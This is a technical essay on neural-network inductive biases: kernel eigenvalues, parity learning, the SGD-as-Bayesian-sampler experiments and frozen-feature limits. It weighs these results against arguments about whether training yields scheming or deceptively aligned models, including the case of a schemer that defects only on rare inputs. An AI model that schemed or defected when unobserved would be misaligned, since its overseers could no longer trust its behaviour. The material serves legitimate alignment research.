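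However, the rate of decay describes only high frequencies, and most data sets are too small to reach them. Yang and Salman calculate that for inputs with 576 coordinates, frequencies up to 5 already contain about 5 × 10¹¹ patterns, while ImageNet, a large public collection of images, has only about 15 million examples. Depth does matter somewhat at these low frequencies. In their calculations, higher frequencies get their largest share of the variance at greater depths, and making the network deeper still reduces that share.

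The choice of activation function can matter much more. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes a polynomial gap between low and high frequencies for ReLU and an exponential gap for infinitely smooth activations. At the other extreme, Yang and Salman found almost no preference for simple functions in deep networks with large random weights and the S-shaped erf activation. With 32 layers and seven yes-or-no inputs, all the nonzero eigenvalues were equal. If the outputs of such a network are rounded to yes or no, they are equally likely to form any odd function, meaning one that reverses its answer when every input is reversed. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, by contrast, the constant function alone accounted for over 80% of the variance. Yang and Salman also proved that a fully connected network's eigenvalues never increase from one even frequency to the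 next, or from one odd frequency to the next, but equal eigenvalues satisfy that rule too. So the bias toward low frequencies holds only for particular architectures and weight scales, including the common ReLU setup.

### Parities on the Boolean cube

The clearest case of a function that kernels rank very low has yes-or-no inputs. Write each input as a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The parity of a set S of coordinates is the product of those coordinates,

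χ_S(x) = ∏ᵢ∈S xᵢ

which is +1 if an even number of them are −1. The degree k of a parity is the number of coordinates in S, and it plays the role that frequency plays on the circle. Any function on these strings is a weighted sum of parities.

Suppose a kernel K depends only on x·x′, as the NNGP and NTK of a fully connected network do when all inputs have the same length. Let zᵢ = xᵢx′ᵢ, which is +1 where the two strings agree and −1 where they differ. Then x·x′ is the sum of the zᵢ, and χ_S(x′) = χ_S(x)χ_S(z). When we average K(x, x′)χ_S(x′) over all x′, χ_S(x) factors out, leaving an average over z that does not depend on x. So χ_S is an eigenfunction, and that average is its eigenvalue. Shuffling the coordinates does not change the sum of the zᵢ, so all parities of degree k have the same eigenvalue.

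This symmetry limits how much variance a kernel can give to any one parity. There are C(d, k) parities of degree k, one for each way to choose k coordinates out of d. If the total variance is 1, the eigenvalues of all the parities add up to 1, so each parity of degree k has an eigenvalue of at most 1/C(d, k). For d = 30 and k = 6 the limit is 1/593,775, and a kernel could reach it only by giving all its variance to degree 6. The NNGP kernel κ₁ of the running example, with the strings rescaled to length 1, gives half its variance to the 30 single coordinates and about 32% to the constant function. The parities of degree 6 together get about 0.4%, or roughly 6 × 10⁻⁹ each.

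A lower bound on the number of examples follows from a short argument by Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*. A kernel method's prediction is always a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), one for each training input. Whatever the targets are, the prediction therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The parities of degree k are C(d, k) mutually uncorrelated functions. A space of n dimensions can capture, on average, at most a fraction n/C(d, k) of each one's variance. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every parity of degree k, a kernel method needs

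n ≥ (1 − ε) C(d, k)

With d = 30, k = 6 and ε = 0.1, that is about 534,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the method misses at least 98.3% of the variance on average. Choosing the training inputs carefully in advance does not help, because the argument does not depend on their being random.

The bound limits what a kernel can guarantee for all the parities at once, so somebody who knew the right six coordinates could still build a kernel that favors them. A kernel that depends only on x·x′ does not favor any coordinates over others. If the training inputs are random, its expected error is the same for every parity of degree 6, so each is as hard to learn as the average.

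Yet a very small network can compute the function. The six relevant coordinates add up to one of seven numbers (−6, −4, …, 6), and the parity alternates between +1 and −1 from each sum to the next. Six ReLU neurons and a constant are enough to fit this alternating pattern. All six neurons must give equal weight to the six relevant coordinates and no weight to the other 24, which practically never happens when the weights are random. In the kernel regime, training cannot move the hidden neurons toward those coordinates, so the kernel has to build the parity from neurons that give weight to all 30.

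Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, tested this on parities of 30 inputs. There are 27,405 parities of degree 4. On one of these, NTK regression with 10,000 examples had a test error of 1.01, about the same as the error of 1 from always guessing zero. An ordinary network with 512 hidden neurons learned the function almost perfectly from the same number of examples. There are only 4,060 parities of degree 3, and on one of these the NTK's error was 0.95 with 2,000 examples and 0.76 with 5,000. It began to learn at about the point when the examples outnumbered the parities.

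The same limit applies to polynomials in general. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) considers inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and any kernel that depends only on the angle between them, which includes the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth. With far fewer than d^(ℓ+1) examples in d dimensions, such a kernel can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so by this bound 50,000 of them would support only a linear function of the pixels. The 98.5% accuracy in Bietti and Bach's tests is too high for a linear function. The bound is too pessimistic for these images, probably because they fill only a small part of the sphere and so have an effective dimension far below 784.

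### What "simple" means for a kernel

These kernels therefore favor functions that are simple in the sense of being smooth or, on yes-or-no inputs, of low degree. Such functions need not be short to describe or quick to compute. Specifying a parity function that multiplies six of 30 coordinates takes about 20 bits to pick out the coordinates, plus a tiny program to multiply them. A linear function with 30 arbitrary coefficients takes 300 bits, at ten bits per coefficient. Yet the kernel κ₁ learns the linear function from not many more than 30 examples, while it needs more than half a million to learn the parity.

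Ganguli and Constantinescu give a second example, on the circle. They fold a line segment in half L times to produce a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with two neurons per layer can do this in L layers, so for L = 12, 24 neurons suffice for 2,048 peaks. NTK regression needs on the order of 4^L examples, about 17 million for L = 12, because the number it needs grows with the frequency of the peaks, even when a small network can compute the function. The kernel does not have this disadvantage when the target is smooth. On single low-frequency cosine waves, NTK regression with 5,000 examples was more accurate than the trained networks.

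Some functions with short descriptions are hard for real networks as well as kernels, so we can't conclude that real networks follow description length where kernels follow smoothness. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried several architectures and optimizers but could not get a network to learn the sawtooth by gradient descent once L reached about 5. The parity of all the input bits is also hard for both. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard gradient methods fail on it even at moderate d, although a network with one hidden layer can express it. Kernels and ordinary networks differ most clearly on the parity of a few bits among many.

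Low degree is also less restrictive than it sounds. The majority vote of three bits is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

Three quarters of the function's variance comes from terms of degree 1 and one quarter from terms of degree 3. A kernel that has learned only the degree-1 part gets every answer right once we round its output to +1 or −1. A classifier whose output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold may therefore not need the parts of a function that the kernel learns last.

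Smoothness also doesn't rule out abrupt changes of behavior. In *One Network Fits All?*, Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) used the NTK to prove that a wide network with one hidden layer can learn to apply a different function in each of several well-separated clusters of inputs. The amount of data needed is the sum of the amounts needed to learn each function separately, times a factor polynomial in the number of clusters. They also considered a decision tree that checks h yes-or-no inputs in turn before choosing a function. Checking whether h bits match a given setting is a polynomial of degree h, and the number of examples needed grows as about d^h. So the kernel can learn a switch that depends on one or two bits from far fewer examples than one that depends on an exact combination of ten.

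The kernel priors cannot be used to support the simplicity argument for scheming, because that argument rests on code length, which they do not measure. They would rank a schemer by how its outputs vary across inputs, and a short goal could produce outputs of high or low degree.

### How data and architecture change the order

The eigenfunctions depend on the distribution of inputs as well as on the kernel. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) finds that the NTK's i-th largest eigenvalue falls as i^(−(d+1)/d) on a sphere and at the same rate on much more general domains of equal dimension. But the input distribution can change which patterns the kernel favors most. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the underlying bias, at least in very deep networks, is toward the principal modes of the data set, the directions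 in which its inputs vary most. In its example, the inputs first pass through a layer of random waves. The usual preference for low frequencies appears if the frequencies of those waves center on zero, and moving the center changes the order in which frequencies are favored.

Architecture can have a larger effect. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights to each patch of the input rather than using all the coordinates at once. Suppose 30 bits are arranged in a ring, and a network has one convolutional layer that covers windows of six neighboring bits, with separate output weights for each position. Its kernel is an average of 30 small kernels, one per window. Only parities whose coordinates all fit inside one window can have a nonzero eigenvalue. There are 961 of these, counting the constant, so on the order of a thousand noise-free examples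 can determine any function the kernel can express. If each window uses κ₁, the parity of six neighboring bits has an eigenvalue of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, over a thousand times its eigenvalue under the fully connected kernel. The parity of six bits that don't fit in one window has an eigenvalue of zero, so this kernel can't learn it from any amount of data.

Many convolutional networks also average their responses over all positions, which is called global pooling. In the example, this merges the 30 shifted copies of each pattern into one, leaving 33 patterns that don't depend on position. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) proves that, for kernels with one convolutional layer, global pooling improves the guarantee on sample size by a factor equal to the number of positions.

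Images rarely shift that rigidly, and a useful bias should also tolerate small distortions. Bietti and Mairal showed that how well convolutional ReLU kernels do this depends on which layers learn. When an image is slightly deformed, the NTK distance between the original and the deformed copy can grow like the square root of the deformation. If only the last layer learns, the distance grows in proportion to the deformation, which is slower for small deformations. Their measurements on handwritten digits showed the same difference. Training all the layers thus lets the kernel fit less regular functions but makes it more sensitive to small changes in the input, the same tradeoff that comes with the slower eigenvalue decay on the sphere.

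Simon and colleagues show that, for any kernel, total learnability from n examples is at most n, so an architecture that makes some patterns easier to learn must make others harder. Convolution is a good trade-off for images because nearby pixels are related. Calculating which patterns are easier for a language model to learn would require the kernel of its architecture and the distribution of its training text. The ordering for fully connected networks on random bits is a poor substitute, because both the architecture and the data differ.

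## The view that random sampling from the prior explains trained networks

We can work out which functions a kernel favors from its eigenvalues, but we need experiments to find out whether trained networks favor the same ones. Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their collaborators, mostly at Oxford, have run the most direct tests. They propose that training resembles drawing random weights until a draw fits the data. If so, nearly all of the inductive bias exists before the first training step.

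Let P_B(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits the training data. Let P_SGD(f) be the probability that training from a random start ends at f. If the hypothesis is right, the two probabilities are close for any f that training has a non-negligible chance of finding.

### A million networks and a hundred images

The group first compared the two probabilities on a small yes-or-no problem in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The main evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, using 10,000 training images. To make functions countable, they treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels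 to 100 test images. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data.

They estimated P_SGD by training a million networks from fresh random weights, stopping each one as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counting how often each labeling of the test images came up. They couldn't estimate P_B by counting random draws, because no realistic number of draws would include a network that gets 10,000 images right. Instead, they conditioned the NNGP on the training labels, written as +1 and −1, drew a million sets of outputs for the test images, and rounded each output to a label.

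The two samples had 913 labelings in common, which covered 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the GP draws. The same few tens of labelings made up 90% of each sample. A labeling's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. On average, trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and GP draws misclassified 1.61%.

Agreement within a factor of ten is close, because these probabilities span many orders of magnitude. The average labeling has a P_B of about 10⁻³⁰, and only about one labeling in 10²⁵ has three or fewer mistakes. Yet random weights that fit the training images usually produce one of these rare labelings.

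Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations on pictures of clothing, on film reviews (with a recurrent network) and on a small set of ionosphere measurements, and with four optimizers besides plain SGD. The match was looser in many of these tests, perhaps because those tests used a different loss function, for which the GP probabilities are only approximate. Adding a pooling step to a convolutional network raised the probability of the best labeling under both P_B and training. I think this strongly supports the hypothesis, because the prior already reflected the improvement before any training.

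Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement in terms of the loss landscape. Each function that fits the data occupies a region of weight space. The chance that random sampling lands in a region is proportional to the region's volume, while the chance that training ends there depends on what share of starting points lead downhill to it. These probabilities need not match, but if two regions differ in volume by twenty orders of magnitude, the details of the descent will rarely change which one is more likely.

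If this picture is right, the agreement should weaken when the volumes are less unequal. The team tested this by randomizing 20% of the training labels, which flattens the posterior. Labelings found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the GP draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks, and the networks' error rose to 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the GP. So sampling predicts training best when a few functions dominate. If schemers and non-schemers had similar volumes, the prior would predict much less reliably which one training finds.

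### Later results from the same group

These experiments are now six years old, and the networks were small even then. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) asks again whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler and answers that it "depends on the neural network".

The thesis compares a small convolutional network with its GP on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs. The GP scored 83.9% overall and the trained networks scored 85.3%. (The thesis labels these figures as errors, but on a two-class task they are almost certainly accuracies.) Despite the similar scores, the two methods got different images right. The GP misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained networks. Mingard attributes the gap to feature learning and concludes that the prior alone is not enough to understand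 generalization.

The thesis also gives a less surprising interpretation of the original result. SGD matches the NNGP only if the weights in all but the last layer stay close to their starting values, as expected in wide networks under standard scaling. The digit experiment may therefore confirm the theory in a setting where it is expected to hold, but provide little evidence about other settings.

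This would also explain why the NTK matched SGD worse than the NNGP did in the 2020 experiments, even though the NTK is supposed to describe gradient descent. About a third of the trained networks produced labelings that never appeared among ten million NTK samples. If the hidden layers barely moved, the NNGP kernel was the right one to use.

The sampling view can fail even without feature learning. Mingard trained five-layer networks on digits with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and very large starting weights. The trained networks averaged 9.8% error, compared with 41% for single draws from the matching GP. The GP's posterior mean would have had about 10% error, so training had found something like the average of the posterior rather than a random draw from it. The difference matters for rare or minority behaviors. In the two-point example, draws from the NNGP posterior give a negative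 output 27% of the time, even though the posterior mean is positive.

### Wentworth's tangent-space hypothesis

In 2021 John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, proposed a related account of training. The survey post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* describes it as a fix for an earlier idea. In 2018, Frankle and Carbin found that they could delete most of a network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and train what was left to about the same accuracy as the full network. In one case 3.6% of the weights were enough. Some people concluded that a big random network already contains a lucky subnetwork, a "winning ticket", and that SGD finds it.

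Wentworth thinks this is implausible, because deleting weights is itself a powerful form of optimization. A subnetwork that recognizes dogs after the other weights are deleted was not recognizing dogs before. He instead takes the tickets to be the functions in the initial network's tangent space, which are all the functions that the linear approximation behind the NTK can reach by changing the weights. Very large networks seem to change their weights only slightly in training, so the solution they reach should be close to one of these functions.

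If Wentworth is right, training selects a solution from a list that the random starting weights have already fixed, rather than building one step by step as evolution built brains. That would be a problem for any safety plan that starts with a harmless network and tries to keep deception from developing, because deceptive functions would be among the candidates from the start.

Deceptive candidates would be on the list only in a weak sense, though. The tangent space of a very wide network contains a function that produces almost any finite set of outputs, good or bad, but the network does not compute any of these functions until training moves it there. Which one training reaches depends on how far the weights have to move. If the network in the two-point example starts at zero on all three inputs, the nearest function that fits both training targets gives 0.216 at the test point, and its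 squared distance from the start is 1.19. Another function also fits both targets but gives −0.5 at the test point, and its squared distance is 2.13. Gradient descent reaches the first. We therefore learn little from a deceptive candidate's presence on the list unless we also know its distance.

According to the survey post, Wentworth relied mainly on the 2020 sampling experiments. Those experiments favored the NNGP over the NTK, so they support at most a narrower version of his hypothesis, in which only the last layer's part of the tangent space matters. One commenter quoted in the post doubts that the small-change assumption holds for recent language models.

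### Simple functions and large volumes

Much of the appeal of the sampling view comes from the idea that random networks favor simple functions. That idea combines two claims, where a function's volume is the share of random weight settings that compute it:

- A: every function with a large volume is simple.
- B: every simple function has a large volume.

Claim A follows from a general bound. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Suppose f has a volume of more than 2⁻ᵏ. Fewer than 2ᵏ functions can have volumes that large, so we can specify f by describing the network and then giving f's position in the list, which takes about k bits. A function with a large volume therefore has a short description. Mingard and colleagues use a practical version,

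P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is a computable estimate of complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The argument works for almost any way of turning parameters into functions, and it sets no minimum for the volume of a simple function. As Mingard and colleagues note, the bound holds even for a uniform distribution, which gives every function equal weight. A full simplicity prior also needs claim B. Solomonoff induction, the ideal case, weights every program by its length alone. It can match any computable predictor after a limited number of mistakes because no short program starts with a negligible weight.

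The group's experiments support claim A and show that some simple functions have large volumes. On the digits, labelings with a high P_B tended to be simple, as measured by how many inputs lie close to a change of label. Mingard and others had earlier proved that a random single-layer network without a bias term is equally likely to produce any ratio of yes to no answers. Lopsided functions are scarce, so each has a larger volume on average, and very lopsided functions are simple. But many simple functions are evenly balanced, and none of these results guarantees them a large volume.

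Parities show that claim B can fail badly. With the NNGP kernel κ₁, a random function f of 30 bits is a sum of parities with independent Gaussian coefficients. If the sign of f equals the parity of six particular bits on every input, then the coefficient of that parity is the average of |f|, and no other coefficient can be larger in size. But the coefficients of the 30 single bits are typically about 0.13 in size, while that of the six-bit parity is typically below 0.0001. The probability that all 30 are no larger than the six-bit parity's coefficient is less than 10⁻⁸⁰. A prior that halved with every bit of program length would give this parity a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, even if its program took 100 bits.

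Ganguli and Constantinescu's parity experiments showed that ordinary networks do not fully share this handicap. Mingard's thesis reports something similar in a toy network with discrete weights, where a penalty on large weights made parities of a few bits much easier to learn by moving the solutions to a region of weight space with little prior probability.

Newer work by the group describes the prior's shape more precisely. The thesis finds that in many networks, a function's prior probability is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), and argues that efficient learning requires such a prior. Solomonoff's prior approaches the same pattern, but two priors can both follow it while ranking functions in completely different orders. *Solomonoff induction* makes the more basic objection that treating this network prior as a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior does not seem useful,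 or perhaps even meaningful.

The simplicity argument about scheming depends on claim B. A schemer's goal might be very short to write down, but claim A only limits how much volume a complicated model can have, so it does not guarantee a simple schemer any volume.

### Path dependence

The sampling view matters to the scheming debate mostly because, if it is right, we could ignore the course of training. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger distinguishes high path dependence, where training runs can produce very different models depending on what happens along the way, from low path dependence, where similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data and then generalized very differently. The Mingard experiments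 are part of the evidence for low path dependence, which Hubinger slightly favored in 2022.

To estimate the chance that training produces a schemer when path dependence is high, we have to ask how many steps lead to one and how much each step improves performance. When path dependence is low, we can compare the finished models directly, as the counting and simplicity arguments do.

The difference also affects what developers can do. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out that low path dependence makes mid-training checks less reliable, because late changes can wipe out the structures they examined. Early interventions are less effective for the same reason. But if SGD is close to a Bayesian sampler, developers might be able to design a prior they like, such as one that penalizes large circuits or long chains of computation.

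Sampling differs slightly from low path dependence, however, because individual draws vary even when the distribution stays the same. In the digit experiment, about half of the trained networks ended at one labeling, and the rest were spread over many others. If schemers made up half of the posterior, each training run would have a 50% chance of producing one, even though the details of the training path made no difference.

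Those details made some difference in the experiments. With the optimizer Adam, raising the number of images per training step from 32 to 512 increased the error on the digits from 1.13% to 2.67%. The thesis also reports that training usually exaggerates the prior's preferences, roughly by raising the odds to a power near 1 or somewhat above it. With a power of 1.2, prior odds of 1,000 to 1 would become about 4,000 to 1. Corrections of that size would hardly matter if the question is only whether the bias toward scheming is closer to ten bits or ten thousand, since a factor of ten is only 3.3 bits.

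It is less clear that the agreement extends to the functions relevant to scheming. The experiments compared the probabilities of labelings of at most 100 test inputs, although Hubinger describes them as comparing the probabilities of final sets of weights. Two networks that agreed on those inputs counted as one function, even if they differed on other inputs or internally. A schemer and a training saint would presumably agree on nearly all ordinary test inputs, so they would have counted as one function. Distinguishing them would require inputs on which the schemer defects, and if fewer than one training run in a million produced a network that defected on those inputs, even a million trained networks would probably not include one.

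## The view that frozen features rule these priors out

Both the sampling view and Wentworth's hypothesis work best if a network's hidden layers barely change in training. In the limits behind the NNGP and the NTK, the hidden layers do not change at all, and other researchers think this rules out both priors as models of deep learning. Their argument is about features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the output weights combine into a prediction. In a trained image network, some features respond to curves or eyes. If training cannot produce such features, a network has them only if its random starting weights happen to provide them.

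### Why the features freeze

Take the network with one hidden layer again:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

Suppose its output at a training input x exceeds the target by e, and gradient descent takes one step with learning rate η. The gradient with respect to wⱼ contains the factor 1/√N, so the step changes wⱼ by

Δwⱼ = −(ηe/√N) vⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x) x

At N = 10,000 the factor 1/√N is 0.01, and each neuron moves by roughly that much. At another input x′, the move changes the neuron's contribution to the output by about

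−(ηe/N) vⱼ² φ′(wⱼ·x) φ′(wⱼ·x′) (x·x′)

Each contribution changes by only about 0.0001. But vⱼ² is never negative, and for ReLU the two slopes are 0 or 1, so all the changes have the same sign. Ten thousand of them add up to a change of order 1. The output can therefore reach its target while every neuron barely changes.

In the two-point example, a network that starts with an output of zero moves its weights a total distance of 1.09 at any width. This movement is spread over N neurons, so a neuron's incoming weights change by about 0.84/√N, or 0.008 at N = 10,000. Those weights have a typical length of 1.4.

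Changes in the output weights vⱼ contribute a similar amount to the new output. The term that multiplies changes in the output weights by changes in the features disappears as N grows, because it is a sum of N products, each containing three factors of about 1/√N, and so totals about 1/√N. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) identifies this missing interaction as the difference from the mean-field limit.

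### Which scalings freeze them

Yang and Hu also work out which ways of scaling a network freeze its features. They let three quantities scale as powers of N: a multiplier on each layer's weights, the variance of that layer's starting weights, and the learning rate. From these powers they calculate a number r such that training changes each feature by about N^(−r).

If r is negative, the features blow up as the network widens. If r is zero, they change by an amount that does not depend on width. If r is positive, the changes vanish as width grows, and Yang and Hu prove that the network then follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Leaving aside scalings that blow up or never change the output, every scaling gives either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both, so the limit cannot be a kernel method with small corrections.

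| Scaling | Learning rate as N grows | r | Features in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | constant | 1/2 | frozen |
| Standard (the default in PyTorch) | shrinks as 1/N | 1/2 | frozen |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | grows as N | 0 | learned |
| Maximal update (Yang and Hu's proposal) | constant | 0 | learned |

The standard scaling freezes features at infinite width because the output explodes in that limit if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/N. A finite network can use a larger rate and learn features, so the table doesn't show what ordinary networks do.

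Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains why the choice of scaling matters. In a random network, the N terms that feed a neuron are independent and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √N times smaller than if they all had the same sign. Once training starts, the weight changes correlate with the activations they multiply, so the terms stop canceling. A feature-learning scaling has to keep both kinds of sum at a reasonable size.

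Yang and Hu prove the classification only for tanh and a smoothed ReLU, and only for a number of training steps that does not grow with width. Their theorem therefore does not exclude a toy model they mention, in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width. Every feature-learning limit they classify starts from zero output, as the mean-field limit does, and then follows a deterministic path, so drawing random weights no longer produces a distribution over functions that could serve as a prior.

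Large width is not even necessary for frozen features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, asked when the loss can fall a long way before the gradients of the output change noticeably. For squared loss, this happens if the ratio

R = |f₀ − y| · |D²f| / |Df|²

is much smaller than 1. Here |f₀ − y| is the distance between the starting outputs and the targets, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If we multiply the output by a constant α, both derivatives grow by a factor of α. As long as the starting output is close to zero, R then shrinks by a factor of α. A tiny movement of the weights is now enough to reach the targets, so even a small network becomes lazy.

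For one hidden layer with an output factor s, Chizat and colleagues show that R is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(Ns). Both terms vanish as N grows if s = 1/√N, but the second term equals 1 at every width if s = 1/N, so increasing the width makes a network lazy only with a suitable output scale.

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" tested the two scalings by training networks to imitate a network with three hidden neurons, on inputs with 100 coordinates. Wide networks generalized poorly with the factor 1/√N, while their test error stayed fairly close to zero with 1/N. The paper also multiplied the outputs of two standard image networks by ten million to force them into the lazy regime. Their test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other. Frozen features probably explain only part of this drop, because two other methods with fixed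 features had scored 82% and 84%, and the lazy networks had not fitted their training data, classifying only 61% and 55% of those images correctly.

### Transfer between tasks

Developers often pretrain a network on one large task and then adapt it to another. One common method discards the output weights, keeps the hidden layers fixed, and trains new output weights on the new task. The result depends only on the feature kernel, which is the product of a neuron's outputs on two inputs, averaged over all neurons. In the frozen limits, this kernel is the same before and after pretraining, so pretraining has no effect. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining still has no effect in these limits if training on the new task also updates every layer beneath the new output layer.

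They demonstrated this with Word2Vec, an early method that represents each word by its hidden-layer vector after training on text. The test consists of analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". On the smaller of two text collections, a feature-learning limit scored 43.3% and a finite network with 1,024 neurons scored 42.6%. The kernel limit picks at random from about 71,000 words and scored practically zero. It had to, because the inputs contain no information about which words are alike and random features can't add any.

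Their other experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A model is given one example each of five characters and has to classify new examples of them. This was a fairer test because the output weights carry over from pretraining, so the theorem about useless pretraining does not apply. The NTK scored only 47.8% and the NNGP 47.6%, compared with 66.4% for the feature-learning limit. Yang and Hu used linear networks for the feature-learning limit because the exact calculation with a nonlinearity would have taken too much computation. Both experiments show that learned features can matter a great deal, but in networks much simpler than those in use.

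If the output weights stay, an NTK network keeps only the function it learned in pretraining, which becomes its starting point for the new task. Starting there can give worse results than training from scratch. Suppose the network in the two-point example has learned to output +1 at x₁ and −1 at x₂. A new task reverses both answers but supplies only the example at x₁. Training moves the output at x₁ by −2 and the output at x₂ by 0.3183/2 of that amount, from −1 to −1.32, when the correct answer at x₂ is now +1. A network trained from scratch on the same example would output −0.16 at x₂, which is closer. A network with a learned feature that equals +1 at x₁ and −1 at x₂ could get both answers right by reversing the sign of one output weight.

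A defender of Wentworth's hypothesis could reply that single neurons are the wrong place to look for features. Interpretability researchers often find features in linear combinations of many neurons, and changes too small to notice in one neuron can add up in a combination. For example, if we give each neuron a coefficient of +1/√N or −1/√N to match the direction of its change, the N changes add up to about 1, as large as the combination's typical starting value. The changes mostly cancel if we choose the signs without regard to training, and then they add up to only about 1/√N.

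The combinations that do change make almost no difference to later learning. In a layer of N neurons, the squared feature values add up to about N, and a changed combination accounts for only about 1 of that. A new output layer learns through the feature kernel, which averages over all the neurons, so the effect vanishes as N grows. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across inputs, would miss the change for the same reason. Yang and Hu's classification confirms that the features change by a non-vanishing amount only if the feature kernel does too.

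The defender can also point out that kernels match real networks on many simple tasks. If kernels capture everything that makes networks good at the original task, transfer must work for some unrelated reason, which seems unlikely. Critics can avoid this conclusion if the match breaks down on harder tasks, and several theorems show that it must on some tasks.

### Theorems that separate fixed from learned features

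A single ReLU neuron is another such task, like the sparse parities, though it looks much easier. On high-dimensional random inputs, about 73% of its variance is linear, 23% is quadratic, and the remaining 3% has degree 4 or higher. The bound of Ghorbani and colleagues implies that a kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn any of that last part, or a trillion for d = 1,000. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) cites earlier results that gradient methods can learn such a neuron outside the kernel regime. Although the example is clear, an error of 3% may not matter much in practice.

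Damian and colleagues proved a larger gap for polynomials of degree p in d coordinates that depend on only q directions. A kernel needs about d^p examples to learn such a polynomial, however small q is, while gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer needs about d²q + dq^p. For d = 1,000, q = 2 and p = 4, and ignoring constants, the kernel needs about a trillion examples and the network about two million.

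Their training procedure explains why the network needs fewer examples. It first subtracts the mean and the linear part from the targets. Then it takes one large step on the hidden weights, with a weight penalty that exactly cancels their starting values, so that only the gradient is left in each neuron. The gradient lies mostly in the q relevant directions, because the target has no curvature in any other direction. After that step, only the output weights are trained, on a problem with q dimensions instead of d. If a second task depends on the same directions, the network needs only about q^p examples to learn it (16 in this case), regardless of d.

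The proof assumes that the target's average curvature reveals every relevant direction. The product x₁x₂x₃ violates this assumption because its positive and negative curvature cancel on average. Damian and colleagues show that some polynomials that violate it are also hard for gradient methods to learn. Using a partly heuristic argument, they estimate that learning them takes about d^(p/2) examples, even if only one direction matters. Learning features helps a lot when the data give an early indication of which features to learn, and much less otherwise.

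All these results assume a particular distribution of inputs, and so did every earlier proof that learned features save computation. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed the assumption and so answered a question that Feldman and colleagues had posed the same year. The functions in question take m blocks of m² bits each. Every block has its own checklist of bits that must have certain values, and the function outputs yes if at least one block passes. A network with one hidden layer can learn any of these functions, whatever the input distribution, in time at most

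exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

where ε is the expected error. The hidden layer takes a single noisy gradient step, and then the output weights train. By contrast, any fixed set of features that makes all these functions linear must contain at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c.

An infinitely wide network has infinitely many features, so a lower bound on the number of features does not directly rule it out. But, as in Hsu's argument, a kernel method trained on n examples has only n functions to combine. If it uses the same training inputs for every function in the class, it would need at least 2^(cm) examples to get all of those functions right on every input.

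Barzilai's result matters more as a proof of principle than as a measure of the gap. If the unstated constants were all 1 and ε were 0.1, the network's guaranteed time would fall below 2^m only when m reached hundreds of millions. The design also connects each hidden neuron to a single block, which gives the network part of the answer in advance. However, the lower bound would still apply to a kernel that used the same knowledge of the blocks.

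### Whether an infinite network already contains every feature

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that freezing the features costs nothing if there are infinitely many of them. An infinitely wide layer contains neurons with every possible setting of the incoming weights, so the output weights only have to pick out the good ones. Write ρ(w) for the density of neurons with incoming weights w, and v(w) for their output weight. Then

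f(x) = ∫ ρ(w) v(w) φ(w·x) dw

Suppose feature learning would have moved the neurons so that their density changed from ρ to ρ′. We can leave the neurons where they are, multiply each output weight by ρ′(w)/ρ(w), and get the same function. This works if ρ is positive everywhere, as it is for normally distributed weights.

Sernau blames the optimizer for the weak results of NTK models. The usual NTK describes plain gradient descent, while most developers use optimizers such as Adam, which adds momentum and adapts the step size. Sernau derived a kernel for a variant of Adam and tested it in place of the fully connected blocks between the attention layers of a six-layer language model. The standard NTK did worse than an ordinary block with a frozen first layer, so the lack of feature learning cannot explain that part of the gap, which the Adam-style kernel closed.

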